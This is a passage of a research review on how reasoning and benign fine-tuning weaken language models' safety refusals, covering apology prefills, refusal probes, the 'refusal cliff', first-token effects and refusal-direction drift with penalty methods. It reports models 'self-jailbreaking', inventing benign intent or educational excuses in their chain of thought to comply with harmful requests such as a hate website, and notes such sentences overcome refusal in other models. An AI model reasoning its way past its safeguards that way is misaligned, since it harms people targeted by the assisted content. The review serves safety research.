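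The larger problem is that the prompts could be supplying the refusals. ICD gives the model several refusals to copy, which doesn't require safety training, and it was the most effective method for both models on both benchmarks. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes how a system prompt and as few as three fixed examples can make a base model respond like an assistant without any fine-tuning. Llama-2-70B performed respectably with a single example. That work studied assistant behavior in general, not how often ICD would make a base model refuse, but it makes this a serious possibility. The self-reminder is a fairer test because it contains no refusals to copy, although a model can follow such an instruction even if its own link is gone.

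The choice of models makes this worse. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* elsewhere gives the R1-distilled series as an example of models that developers did not train from safety-trained ones. If so, these models had no earlier safety training for a prompt to reactivate, and the refusals would have to come from pretraining, the R1 outputs used in distillation, or the prompt itself. But Yong and Bach trace at least one model in the series, the small R1-distilled Qwen model from which Nvidia made Nemotron, back to the safety-trained Qwen2.5-Instruct.

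The same doubt applies to the labeling test, because two of Yong and Bach's nine models are R1-distilled and another, Nemotron, descends from a different R1-distilled model. If these three never had safety training, they label harmful requests correctly without it.

### Starting the answer with an apology

Guo and colleagues used a prompt-free method and versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they had given additional safety training. The training data paired harmful requests from an existing dataset with refusals written by GPT-4o. Align-256 was trained on 256 examples and Align-10k on about 10,000. Before any benign fine-tuning, neither version gave a harmful answer to any of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, the benchmark that Qi and colleagues used.

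They then fine-tuned both versions on 100 Alpaca examples, which is benign fine-tuning but not reasoning training. This raised the attack success rate to 85.70% for Align-256 and 59.60% for Align-10k. Finally, they began each answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" and let the model continue. The rate fell to 34.85% for Align-256 and 2.12% (7 of 330 requests) for Align-10k.

Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed phrase contains no knowledge about safety, so the model must still have had that knowledge.

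The missing control is a model that nobody trained to refuse. Qi and colleagues came close to supplying it in 2024, when they started base models' answers with refusal phrases. A longer phrase almost eliminated harmful answers, and just "I apologize", which is closer to the phrase that Guo and colleagues used, also had a large effect.

These models started with different rates of harmful answers, so the last column gives the factor by which the apology reduced the odds of a harmful answer. The odds are the number of harmful answers for each answer that isn't harmful.

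| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers, no phrase | Harmful answers, with apology | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | None | 68.6% | 14.4% | 13 times |
| Gemma-7B base | None | 85.4% | 14.1% | 36 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Align-256, then Alpaca | Instruct model plus 256 refusals | 85.7% | 34.9% | 11 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Align-10k, then Alpaca | Instruct model plus about 10,000 refusals | 59.6% | 2.1% | 68 times |

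The apology helped Align-256 no more than it helped base models, and if anything less. About a third of Align-256's answers were still harmful. Fine-tuning on Alpaca may have taught the model to give a full answer whatever the opening. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, phrases and judges. But Qi and colleagues explain their result by pretraining, and the same explanation would cover Align-256, so its result is not evidence that safety training survived.

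The apology reduced the odds of a harmful answer much more for Align-10k than for Align-256. Both versions had the same original model, the same Alpaca fine-tuning and the same benchmark, so pretraining can't explain the gap. Some effect of Align-10k's additional safety training must have remained after the model stopped refusing most requests. The factor of 68 is imprecise because it is based on seven harmful answers, but even with 14 it would be about 34.

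What remained could be a link between recognizing harm and refusing, as Guo and colleagues believe, or a habit of finishing GPT-4o's refusals. With the batch size and number of passes they report, Align-256 trained on those refusals for about 64 steps and Align-10k for about 2,500. If many of the refusals opened with an apology, Align-10k would have learned thoroughly what comes next, and it might continue an apology into a refusal whatever the request.

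Testing the apology on harmless requests would separate these possibilities. A model that has kept the link should still give a bread recipe after "I'm sorry" but refuse to help with a bomb, while a model that has kept only the habit should refuse both. Guo and colleagues report the apology's effect only on harmful requests. They also don't report its effect on the ordinary Instruct model, which answered 75.4% of the requests harmfully after the same fine-tuning. Testing the apology on that model would show whether its effect grows steadily with the amount of safety training.

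### Base models that already refuse

Models that have never learned to refuse are less common than they used to be. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, when given 200 undisguised harmful requests, a Ministral base model refused 29.5%, a Llama base model 47.5% and a Qwen base model 97.5%. One suggested reason is that developers now filter pretraining data for safety or include examples written to teach it. Orgad and colleagues also noticed refusals in pretrained Qwen models and suspect that these models had received at least some safety training.

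So pretraining may supply part of the refusal behavior as well as the recognition of harm. This matters especially for reasoning models, because seven of the nine that Yong and Bach tested descend from Qwen. When one of these models refuses again after a reminder or an apology, the refusal could come from pretraining, later safety training or both. A recent Qwen base model would also be a poor control, since it may refuse nearly everything before anyone intervenes.

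A better experiment would begin with a base model that answers most harmful requests. Researchers would give one copy safety training, fine-tune both copies on the same mathematics problems, and try the same reminders and apologies on each. If the copy with safety training refused more harmful requests, and no more harmless ones, the difference would have to come from safety training that survived the fine-tuning. The OLMo 3 family contains an approximate pair, because its developers trained one version on mathematics straight from the base model and gave others refusal training first.

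## Where refusal is lost during the chain of thought

A reasoning model can write hundreds of words between reading a request and answering it. Researchers have proposed three points in that text where the tendency to refuse disappears: the first word, the arguments that follow, and the last few tokens before the answer. If any of these is right, the model still had some tendency to refuse when it began to write, so training can't have erased that tendency completely.

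### The same weights with and without a chain of thought

Like Latif and colleagues, Yan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, turning it off with a prompt tag that leaves the chain of thought empty. They gave four models harmful requests and mathematics problems, and again counted an answer as harmful if GPT-4.1 scored it 3 or higher.

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking on | Harmful answers, thinking off | Mathematics accuracy, on | Mathematics accuracy, off |
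|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.94% | 15.39% | 35.09% | 8.33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.72% | 9.76% | 43.14% | 15.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.12% | 7.63% | 42.86% | 11.67% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.10% | 7.41% | 42.11% | 41.67% |

Turning thinking on raised the rate of harmful answers in every model, by 6 to 15.5 percentage points. Each model has the same weights with thinking on or off, so whatever makes Qwen3-32B refuse a request with thinking off is still there when it thinks and then complies. Erased knowledge therefore can't explain this model's harmful answers to at least 15% of the requests.

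This is good evidence that a chain of thought can override refusal, but weaker evidence that mathematics training reduces refusals in the same way. The developers trained these finished models to work in both modes, and the test doesn't compare them with earlier versions. Thinking may also make answers more detailed, which could push a vague answer over the threshold without changing whether the model decides to help.

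In Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers but barely changed mathematics accuracy. Thinking therefore does not simply reduce safety in proportion to how much it improves reasoning.

Yan and colleagues think the kind of reasoning matters more. They describe three habits that save effort: seeking support for a first response without re-examining it, relying on familiar options, and settling for partial compliance with the instructions. When they inserted statements of these habits into the chain of thought of eight models, harmful answers rose by about 10% on average compared with when they inserted instructions to avoid them.

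They then had GPT-4o-mini edit worked solutions to school mathematics problems into two sets of similar length, one with these habits and one without. Fine-tuning on the solutions with the habits raised the rate of harmful answers in all eight models. Fine-tuning on the solutions without them lowered the rate in five models and raised it by 1 point or less in two. It also raised the rate by 29 points in Mixtral-8x7B, so the habits can't be the whole explanation.

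### Signals inside Qwen3-4B

Yan and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B's harm and refusal signals with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the harm signal stayed clear across layers and tokens, but the activations for refused and fulfilled requests overlapped throughout the chain of thought. With thinking off, those activations separated, especially in the later layers and inside the empty space where the chain of thought would have been.

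The link between the harm signal and the refusal signal still exists, because the same weights produce a clear refusal signal when thinking is off. The model doesn't use that link consistently while thinking, so the harm signal is clear but the refusal signal isn't. Without the thinking-off result, this pattern would suggest that the link was gone.

The overlap may be partly an artifact, because Yan and colleagues averaged the scores over many chain-of-thought tokens, which could hide a refusal signal that was strong for only one sentence. The harm signal may partly reflect differences in style and subject, because the harmful requests came from HEx-PHI and the harmless ones from Alpaca.

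The empty space may itself encourage refusal. Yan and colleagues found attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, that focused on this space when the model began its answer with thinking off. With thinking on, the example head they describe focused on the word that marks the start of the assistant's turn. Disabling these heads weakened the refusal signal more than disabling random heads did. So turning thinking off may remove bad reasoning and also supply a cue that the model associates with refusing.

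### Self-jailbreaking, sentence by sentence

To locate the change, Yong and Bach examined the 26 sentences of reasoning that s1.1-7B wrote before agreeing to help with a white supremacist website, the example from the previous section. The model first treated the request as a task to break into steps. In the sixth sentence it wrote that promoting hate is illegal in many places. In the seventh it raised the possibility of declining, but also suggested a mock site for educational purposes. Later, with no support from the request, it suggested that the user was curious or writing a story, and then that the user might be a student researching extremism. By the twenty-first sentence it was planning general instructions with warnings attached.

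The model probably did not copy these excuses from its training data. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training data for the most common self-jailbreaking phrases, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none.

To see what such sentences do to the activations, they computed two directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which s1.1-7B descends. They gave it 100 questions from XSTest, a benchmark for detecting excessive refusals, under pairs of opposite instructions. For the compliance direction, the instructions were to help with everything or to decline everything. For the perceived-harmfulness direction, they were to label every request unsafe or every request safe. The difference in average activations under the opposite instructions gave a direction v at each layer. The score for an activation h at layer ℓ is

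$$\text{score}_\ell = \frac{\langle h_\ell, v_\ell \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

The numerator measures how far the activation points along the direction. V joins the direction vectors from all layers, and dividing by its length puts the layers on a common scale.

At the last token of the prompt, before either model had written anything, the compliance score for harmful requests was strongly negative in the original Qwen model and strongly positive in s1.1-7B. Reasoning training had therefore made the model much more inclined to comply even before it began its chain of thought. We can't tell why from the score, because either a stronger tendency to answer or a weaker link from harm to refusal would raise it.

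The perceived-harmfulness score is less reliable at this point. Harmful requests scored as safe when Yong and Bach computed the direction from response tokens, but the same requests scored as very harmful in both models when they computed it from prompt tokens. In the website example, the score fell at the main self-jailbreaking sentences with either method, so changes in the score are more informative than its level. Their description of the example is also unclear, since it says that the values decrease and also become less negative.

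### The regenerated sentences

To rule out the possibility that scores drift as the chain of thought gets longer, regardless of content, Yong and Bach ran a controlled comparison. In 102 hand-checked cases of self-jailbreaking, they stopped the model at the relevant sentence and made it rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer judged it to be self-jailbreaking. The text before the sentence stayed the same, so any later difference in the scores had to come from the sentence itself.

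| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original, self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten, not self-jailbreaking | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Yong and Bach report uncertainties between 0.4 and 0.8, so the differences are clear. In a separate breakdown, the pattern was the same for all six types of excuse. Assuming benign intent reduced perceived harmfulness the most, by 4.1, and speculating about legal exceptions reduced it the least, by 1.9.

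This control is well designed, but it only measures activations. Yong and Bach don't report how often the model refused after it continued from a rewritten sentence, so we know that the excuses make the model's internal state look more compliant, but not how many harmful answers they cause.

### Steering the model back to refusal

They came closer to the answers with steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes:

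$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_\ell v_\ell$$

Yong and Bach applied this steering at all layers, starting immediately after a self-jailbreaking sentence. Without steering, about 90% of the answers scored 3 out of 5 for harmfulness, the score for an accurate outline with some specific details. The model refused more often as they added more of the perceived-harmfulness direction, and also when they steered it away from compliance. In the website example, the model refused when they set the strength at each layer to reverse the measured loss of perceived harmfulness, scaled down to keep the text fluent.

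The perceived-harmfulness direction appears to be distinct from the refusal direction. The two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, and steering with them has different effects. When the model was asked whether a harmful request could cause harm, steering against compliance made it decline to answer, while steering against perceived harmfulness made it call the request safe.

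When Yong and Bach increased the harm signal (s in the formula from the section on predictions), refusals returned. The link from that signal to refusal (w) must therefore have at least partly survived. To find out whether reasoning training weakened the link, they would have to steer the original Qwen model by the same amount and compare the results, but they report these steering results only for s1.1-7B.

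Another of their experiments supports override more directly. They added self-jailbreaking sentences written by s1.1-7B to harmful prompts and gave the combined text to models without reasoning training. The sentences overcame refusal in the original Qwen model and in models from other families, so they can overcome refusal even in a model that reasoning training has not damaged. The effect of reasoning training was, at least in part, that the model began to write such sentences itself.

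### How much self-jailbreaking explains

Poor detection is unlikely to explain why self-jailbreaking appears in only 20 to 60% of the harmful answers. Yong and Bach checked GPT-5 against 250 hand-labeled examples, and it detected 93% of the chains of thought that contained self-jailbreaking. But they limited the reasoning to 500 tokens, so they may have missed excuses that a model would have written later.

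An excuse in the chain of thought doesn't prove that it caused the answer. Yong and Bach made a safer version of s1.1-7B by adding a few safety examples to its training data. About 37% of that model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking, but the model refused anyway. Its compliance score at the end of the prompt was also lower than the original model's. An excuse therefore seems to matter most when the model is already inclined to answer, and it may be unnecessary for 40 to 80% of the harmful answers.

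### The refusal cliff

A different account places the loss after the reasoning, in the few tokens that close the chain of thought. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict whether a model would refuse. From an activation h it computes

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \sigma(W^{\top}h + b)$$

W and b are the probe's learned weights and offset, and σ turns the result into a probability, which Yin and colleagues call the refusal score. The training examples were harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. For each example, they used the last layer's activation at the final token, after the end of the chain of thought. The probe reached over 95% accuracy on held-out examples.

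Yin and colleagues then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that often gave harmful answers, the score rose gradually, leveled off about as high as in safer models, and then dropped sharply at the closing tokens. This drop, which they call the refusal cliff, was larger in deeper layers. Safer models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and a thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, the drop shrank and the model refused more often.

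They interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the last moment. The drop at the end is probably real, but we would expect it in any model that is about to comply. The last layer's activation at the final token determines the first word of the answer, so a low score there may mean little more than that the answer won't begin with an apology.

The high score during the reasoning is harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refused requests that were all harmful and answered requests that were all harmless, so it could have learned to detect harm instead of refusal. They also trained it only on final tokens, then applied it to tokens in the middle of the reasoning without checking what it measures there. The result would look much the same if the model represented harm throughout its reasoning but never represented an intention to refuse.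 A better probe would compare refused and answered requests that are all harmful, as Yan and colleagues did for their refusal signal. That signal did not separate refused from fulfilled requests during the chain of thought.

Yin and colleagues have stronger evidence from an intervention. They measured how much each attention head's output at the closing tokens raised or lowered the refusal score, and found that a small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered it strongly. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. The 7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled models originally gave harmful answers to about 31% and 32% of JailbreakBench requests.

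So these models could still refuse, and a few components were suppressing refusals. But the tests used only harmful requests, so we don't know whether the altered models also refused harmless ones. Yin and colleagues warn that disabling heads can harm other abilities, and that disabling too many can make the output collapse.

### The first word

The opposite proposal puts the loss at the very beginning. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared three R1-distilled models with chat models from the same families: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 7-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They located attention heads that contributed to refusal in the chat models and used them to derive a refusal vector v for each layer. The refusal strength at token t is the average over all L layers:

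$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h_{\ell,t} \cdot v_\ell$$

While reading harmful requests, the reasoning models had scores partly in line with those of the chat models. At the first generated token, the chat models' scores stayed high and the reasoning models' scores fell. To measure this, Yang and colleagues took the gap G between the two models' scores and calculated how much it widened from the last prompt token to the first generated one:

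$$R = \frac{G_0 - G_{-1}}{\text{average size of the four scores}}$$

On 100 harmful requests, R averaged 189% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

They traced the drop to the way these models begin their reasoning. Nearly all the responses they sampled from the two smaller models began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright". They then used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words. In the deep layers, "Okay" and "Alright" rose toward the top of the ranking, while words that begin refusals fell. In the last layer of the 32-layer model, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45, leaving almost no probability for other words.

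The same drop occurred in responses that ended in refusals. These models start their reasoning with "Okay," so the word doesn't show that they have decided to comply. The score on a refusal vector derived from chat models that begin with "I'm sorry" would fall at "Okay" whatever the model did next. The 8-billion-parameter model's score also dropped on harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model had a much smaller drop than the 8-billion-parameter model but gave more harmful answers, so the size of the drop doesn't match the amount of harm, at least in these two models.

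The opening still has a large effect on what follows. Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety" or the phrase "Let's think about safety first." They also added the refusal vector at the first generated token. Finally, they trained a single artificial token on 1,000 safety examples without changing the model's weights, and placed it at the beginning or end of the prompt. The table gives the rate of harmful answers on StrongReject and, where reported, the error rate on XSTest, which they use to measure excessive refusal.

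| Addition | Harmful answers, 7B | Harmful answers, 8B | XSTest errors, 7B | XSTest errors, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% | – | – |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 24.6% | 10.5% | 38.0% | 22.4% |
| Refusal vector | 15.0% | 7.4% | – | – |
| Trained token, end of prompt | 4.8% | 2.2% | 37.2% | 11.6% |
| Trained token, start of prompt | 64.9% | 41.9% | – | – |

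The single word "Safety" can't contain instructions for telling a fraud request from a harmless one, so the models must already have known how to do that and how to refuse. However, the word is also a reminder to be careful, and the higher XSTest errors suggest that the longer phrase made the models refuse harmless requests too. The trained token is more selective in the 8-billion-parameter model, where XSTest errors rose by only about 6 points while harmful answers nearly disappeared. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it caused about as many errors as the phrase.

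Yang and colleagues also measured which words in the request contributed most to the choice of the opening word. In the reasoning models, words that set the task, such as "write" and "tutorial", contributed 3.3 to 3.5 times as much as the harmful words, compared with about twice as much in the chat models. Yet the harmful words ranked slightly higher in the reasoning models than in the chat models. This is roughly what override predicts, because the model would still recognize harm but the task words would have more influence. The comparison is imperfect, because they measured contributions toward "Okay" in the reasoning models and toward "Sorry" in the chat models.

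### Rerunning the reasoning from different points

All of these internal signals depend on how the researchers define refusal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) avoided that problem in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* by using only the generated text. They had four models each write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. They then sampled five answers from each completed chain, and an automatic judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

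For each request i, they compared two standard deviations. One covers all the answers to the request, and the other covers only the answers that follow the same chain of thought j:

$$\sigma[s_i] \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i}\sigma[s_{ij}]$$

Here k is the number of chains. Suppose one chain always leads to refusal and another always leads to full compliance. The standard deviation is then 0.5 over all the answers and 0 within each chain. If the outcome were determined before the chain of thought began, the choice of chain would make no difference, and the two standard deviations would be about the same.

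Fixing the chain of thought reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the remaining standard deviation was only 0.003. For the requests that the models refused every time, this method can't show when the decision occurred.

To find where in the chain the outcome was decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 requests per model for which different chains led to opposite outcomes. They cut each chain after every sentence and had the model finish the reasoning and answer ten times from each cut. In the 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled Llama model, the first few sentences settled most of the outcomes, and often the first sentence was enough. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled gradually over the whole chain.

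The best example is a request for help with identity theft. When the Llama model's reasoning began with a statement that someone was asking how to commit identity theft, its average score over 15 runs was 0.00. When it began with a statement that the model itself was trying to figure out how someone might do it, the average was 0.98. With the same openings, the R1-distilled Qwen model scored 0.13 and 1.00. Both models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which may be where the pattern comes from.

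All five openings they list for this request start with "Okay, so", which means the first word can't have decided these outcomes. The openings differ in whether the model describes someone else's request or a problem it has to solve. The s1.1-7B chain about the website also opens with the model saying it needs to figure out how to make one, which is a natural way to start a mathematics problem. This fits Kotha and colleagues' idea that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from the prompt. The pattern isn't perfect, since one opening in which the Llama model tries to figure out how to educate someone about identity theft scored only 0.18.

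### Can all three accounts be true?

| Proposed place | Study | Models | Signal | What restored refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Yang and colleagues | R1-distilled Llama 8B, Qwen 7B and 14B | Refusal vectors from related chat models | Safety words, a refusal vector or a trained token at the start of the reasoning |
| Middle | Yong and Bach | s1.1-7B | Compliance and perceived harmfulness | Steering after an excuse |
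| End | Yin and colleagues | Several, including R1-distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B | Probe trained on final tokens | Disabling attention heads |

Yang and colleagues report that the refusal signal collapses at the first word, while Yin and colleagues report that it stays high until the last few tokens. Both groups tested the R1-distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B models, so their results conflict if each is meant to identify the only place where refusal disappears. The most likely explanation is that they measured different things. Yang and colleagues' vectors may mostly track whether the model is about to write a refusal, while Yin and colleagues' probe may mostly track harm until the closing tokens. If so, the results are compatible, and the models recognize harm throughout even though they start every response with something other than a refusal.

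The resampling results are evidence against a last-minute reversal. In the R1-distilled Llama model, Yamaguchi and colleagues could often predict the outcome from the opening sentence, long before the closing tokens. The refusal cliff may be where an earlier decision becomes visible as the model turns to its answer. These results apply only to the requests they selected, where the model's answer varied. For requests that a model nearly always answers, the outcome may be settled before it writes anything.

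The successful interventions don't show where refusal is lost either, because a strong push toward refusal might work at many points, including points where nothing had gone wrong. Position matters somewhat, since the trained token failed at the start of the prompt, but none of the three studies applied the same intervention at the beginning, middle and end of one model's reasoning.

For some requests, the opening, the arguments and the closing tokens could each contribute to the loss of refusal. The model could treat the request as a problem to solve, generate an argument for continuing, and carry that decision into the answer. The mix probably varies between models. GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought, and its decisions formed gradually. It is also larger than the distilled models and was trained differently, so Yamaguchi and colleagues can't say which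 difference matters.

The doubt about whether the R1-distilled models ever had safety training matters here too. Yamaguchi and colleagues say these models started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found no documented safety training for the distilled models. Yang and colleagues say the Qwen model started from the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math. If DeepSeek started from base models, the chat models in these comparisons are related to the reasoning models but are not earlier versions of them, so a gap between the two doesn't show that anything was forgotten or overridden.

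The s1.1-7B model doesn't have this problem, because it descends directly from a chat model that refused nearly all the harmful requests. In s1.1-7B, the compliance score was already high at the end of the prompt, and the excuses in its chain of thought raised it further. The chain of thought therefore probably accounts for only part of the loss, and the rest has to come from a change in how the model responds to the prompt.

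## Drift of the refusal direction

Several groups have studied how fine-tuning changes a model's response to the prompt itself by examining the refusal direction, the direction in activation space that separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers. They report that this direction drifts during fine-tuning, and that models keep more of their refusals when training penalizes movement along it.

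### A difference between two averages

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the method that the later studies build on. They gave 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to each of 13 open chat models, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. At each layer ℓ, they averaged the activations for the harmful instructions (μ) and for the harmless ones (ν), and subtracted one average from the other:

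$$r_\ell = \mu_\ell - \nu_\ell$$

The vector r points from one average to the other, and its length is the distance between them. Such a vector can be computed for any two groups of prompts, whether or not it affects the model's behavior, so Arditi and colleagues also tested whether r does. When they added r to the activations for harmless instructions, the models began refusing those as well. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

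To measure drift, researchers compute r before and after fine-tuning and take the cosine of the angle between the two results:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{r_{\text{before}} \cdot r_{\text{after}}}{\lVert r_{\text{before}} \rVert \, \lVert r_{\text{after}} \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the direction has not turned, and a cosine of 0 means the new direction is perpendicular to the old one.

### Turning, shrinking and sliding

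An invented example shows what this measure leaves out. Suppose activations have only two dimensions and, before fine-tuning, average (0, 0) on harmless prompts and (1, 0) on harmful prompts, so the refusal direction is (1, 0). Fine-tuning could change this in at least three ways.

| Change | Harmless average | Harmful average | Cosine | Gap between averages | Harmful average's position on the old line |
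|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Shrink | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slide | (−0.8, 0) | (0.2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

If the refusal direction rotates until its cosine with the original is 0.8, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts can still be as far apart as before. The later layers receive the full signal if they have rotated to match, but only 80% of it if they still respond to the old direction.

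If fine-tuning shrinks the refusal vector without rotating it, the cosine between the old and new vectors stays at 1 even if most of the signal is gone. Drift and loss of signal therefore need separate measurements. A classifier might still separate the two groups of prompts perfectly after the vector shrinks, if the prompts within each group lie close together.

A slide moves every prompt by the same amount toward answering. Override in its simplest form would look like this, since a stronger general tendency to answer would affect harmful and harmless prompts alike. The averages for harmful and harmless prompts move together, so the difference between them stays the same, and so do the cosine and the gap. A study that reported only cosines could therefore find no drift in a model that had stopped refusing purely because of override.

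### What moves during fine-tuning

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Their training data combined 6,659 reasoning problems, each with a chain of thought, with 10,000 Alpaca dialogues. They trained LoRA adapters on the attention modules for ten epochs (passes through the data) and extracted the refusal direction again at several checkpoints.

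The refusal direction turned in all three models. The largest shift came within the first epoch, and the last five epochs added comparatively little. The drift tended to grow with depth in the two Llama models. In Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers, though it was also strong in the deep layers. Du and colleagues suggest that the early shift occurs because training loss is high at the start, which makes the first weight changes large. The timing resembles that of Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment, in which old answers collapsed within 150 training steps.

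Du and colleagues scale all directions to the same length before comparing them. Their cosine similarities therefore show that the direction rotated, but not whether the gap between activations for harmful and harmless prompts shrank or whether both groups of activations shifted.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured turning and signal strength separately. They treat refusal as a cone, a region that several directions span together. If the columns of B₀ and Bₜ are the directions before and after fine-tuning, and k is the number of directions, then

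$$\text{Drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top} B_t \rVert_*$$

The starred bars denote the sum of the cosines of the angles between the two sets. When each set has a single direction, the formula reduces to 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this drift rose from 0 to 0.31 over 1,000 training steps. The strength of harmful prompts' activations along the original directions fell from 1.00 to 0.68, and the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. These figures are consistent with a rotation with little shrinking, because that much rotation alone would leave a strength of about 0.69. The match is also close at earlier checkpoints, such as step 200, where the drift of 0.13 would leave 0.87 and the measured strength was 0.85.

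This evidence is only suggestive, because the strength figure covers the whole activation for a harmful prompt, not the gap between harmful and harmless prompts. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also present these measurements as effects of fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which may damage a model differently from fine-tuning on mathematics.

### Why reasoning training might push against refusal

Yan and colleagues had already proposed that reasoning and safety share neurons. To explain why harmless training would disturb refusal, Zhu and colleagues asked instead whether reasoning and safety correspond to opposing directions in Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

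Their safety direction differs from the one in the 2024 study. They took 520 harmful requests, paired each with a refusal and with a compliant answer, and subtracted the average activation for the compliant versions from the average for the refusals. Both versions contain the same request, so the difference can't come from how harmful the request is. But they used the same refusal text every time, and acknowledge that the direction may not cover the variety of natural refusals.

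They derived the reasoning direction by comparing correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics and science problems. They computed the cosine between it and the refusal direction after a rescaling that removes correlations common to all activations. The cosine was negative from layer 10 onward in the smaller model and from layer 4 onward in the larger one, with an average size of about 0.13. Improving at reasoning would therefore push activations slightly away from refusal. In the last three layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the cosines were much more negative, between −0.68 and −0.75.

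The reasoning direction may partly reflect who wrote each solution, because the correct solutions came from reference answers while the models wrote the incorrect ones.

The movement that fine-tuning actually caused was also less regular than the cosines suggest. Zhu and colleagues defined displacement as the change in an activation h measured along the safety direction Ŝ:

$$d_\ell = (h_{\text{after},\ell} - h_{\text{before},\ell}) \cdot \hat{S}_\ell$$

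In some layers, fine-tuning changed activations much more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The 7-billion-parameter model had five such layers, and in all of them the displacement along the refusal direction on harmful prompts was negative (away from refusal), with an average of −7.08. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the displacement was positive in some of these layers and negative in others, and the average was close to zero. The rate of harmful answers roughly doubled in both models, so a steady push away from refusal may explain the larger model's increase but can't fully explain the smaller one's.

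### Training with a penalty

All three groups then tried to preserve refusals by penalizing this kind of movement. Du and colleagues add the absolute displacement to the training loss, summed over every layer and every token of the training responses. Zhu and colleagues square the displacement and average it over a chosen set of layers M:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^{\,2}$$

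The first term is the ordinary loss on the new data, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri freeze the model, train small edits to its activations, and penalize the part of each edit that lies in the span of the refusal directions.

Each method computes the penalty on the new training data and doesn't train on the harmful requests used to find the direction. Zhu and colleagues argue that the protection carries over to harmful requests because a LoRA addition makes the same change to the weights for every input. This makes the carry-over plausible but doesn't guarantee it, since the same weight change can affect different activations quite differently.

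The table shows how often the models refused. Where a study reports harmful answers or failed refusals, the table gives the remainder.

| Study | Model | New training data | Original model | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Fine-tuned, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Reasoning and dialogue | 93.9% | 38.8% | 79.5% |
| Du and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Reasoning and dialogue | 94.3% | 28.7% | 62.1% |
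| Du and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | Reasoning and dialogue | 81.1% | 30.9% | 66.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Reasoning | 90.0% | 79.7% | 90.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 86.7% | 74.7% | 88.7% |
| Asif and Mohammadi Amiri | Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | – | 58.0% | 95.0% |
| Asif and Mohammadi Amiri | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | – | 64.0% | 96.5% |

The penalty helped in every row, but the studies are not equally informative about why.

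Zhu and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison, because their two versions of each model differ only in the penalty. The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on a graduate-level science test, from 35.7% to 31.3% in the larger model and from 28.6% to 25.9% in the smaller one. With the penalty, both scored lower than the models that had received no reasoning training.

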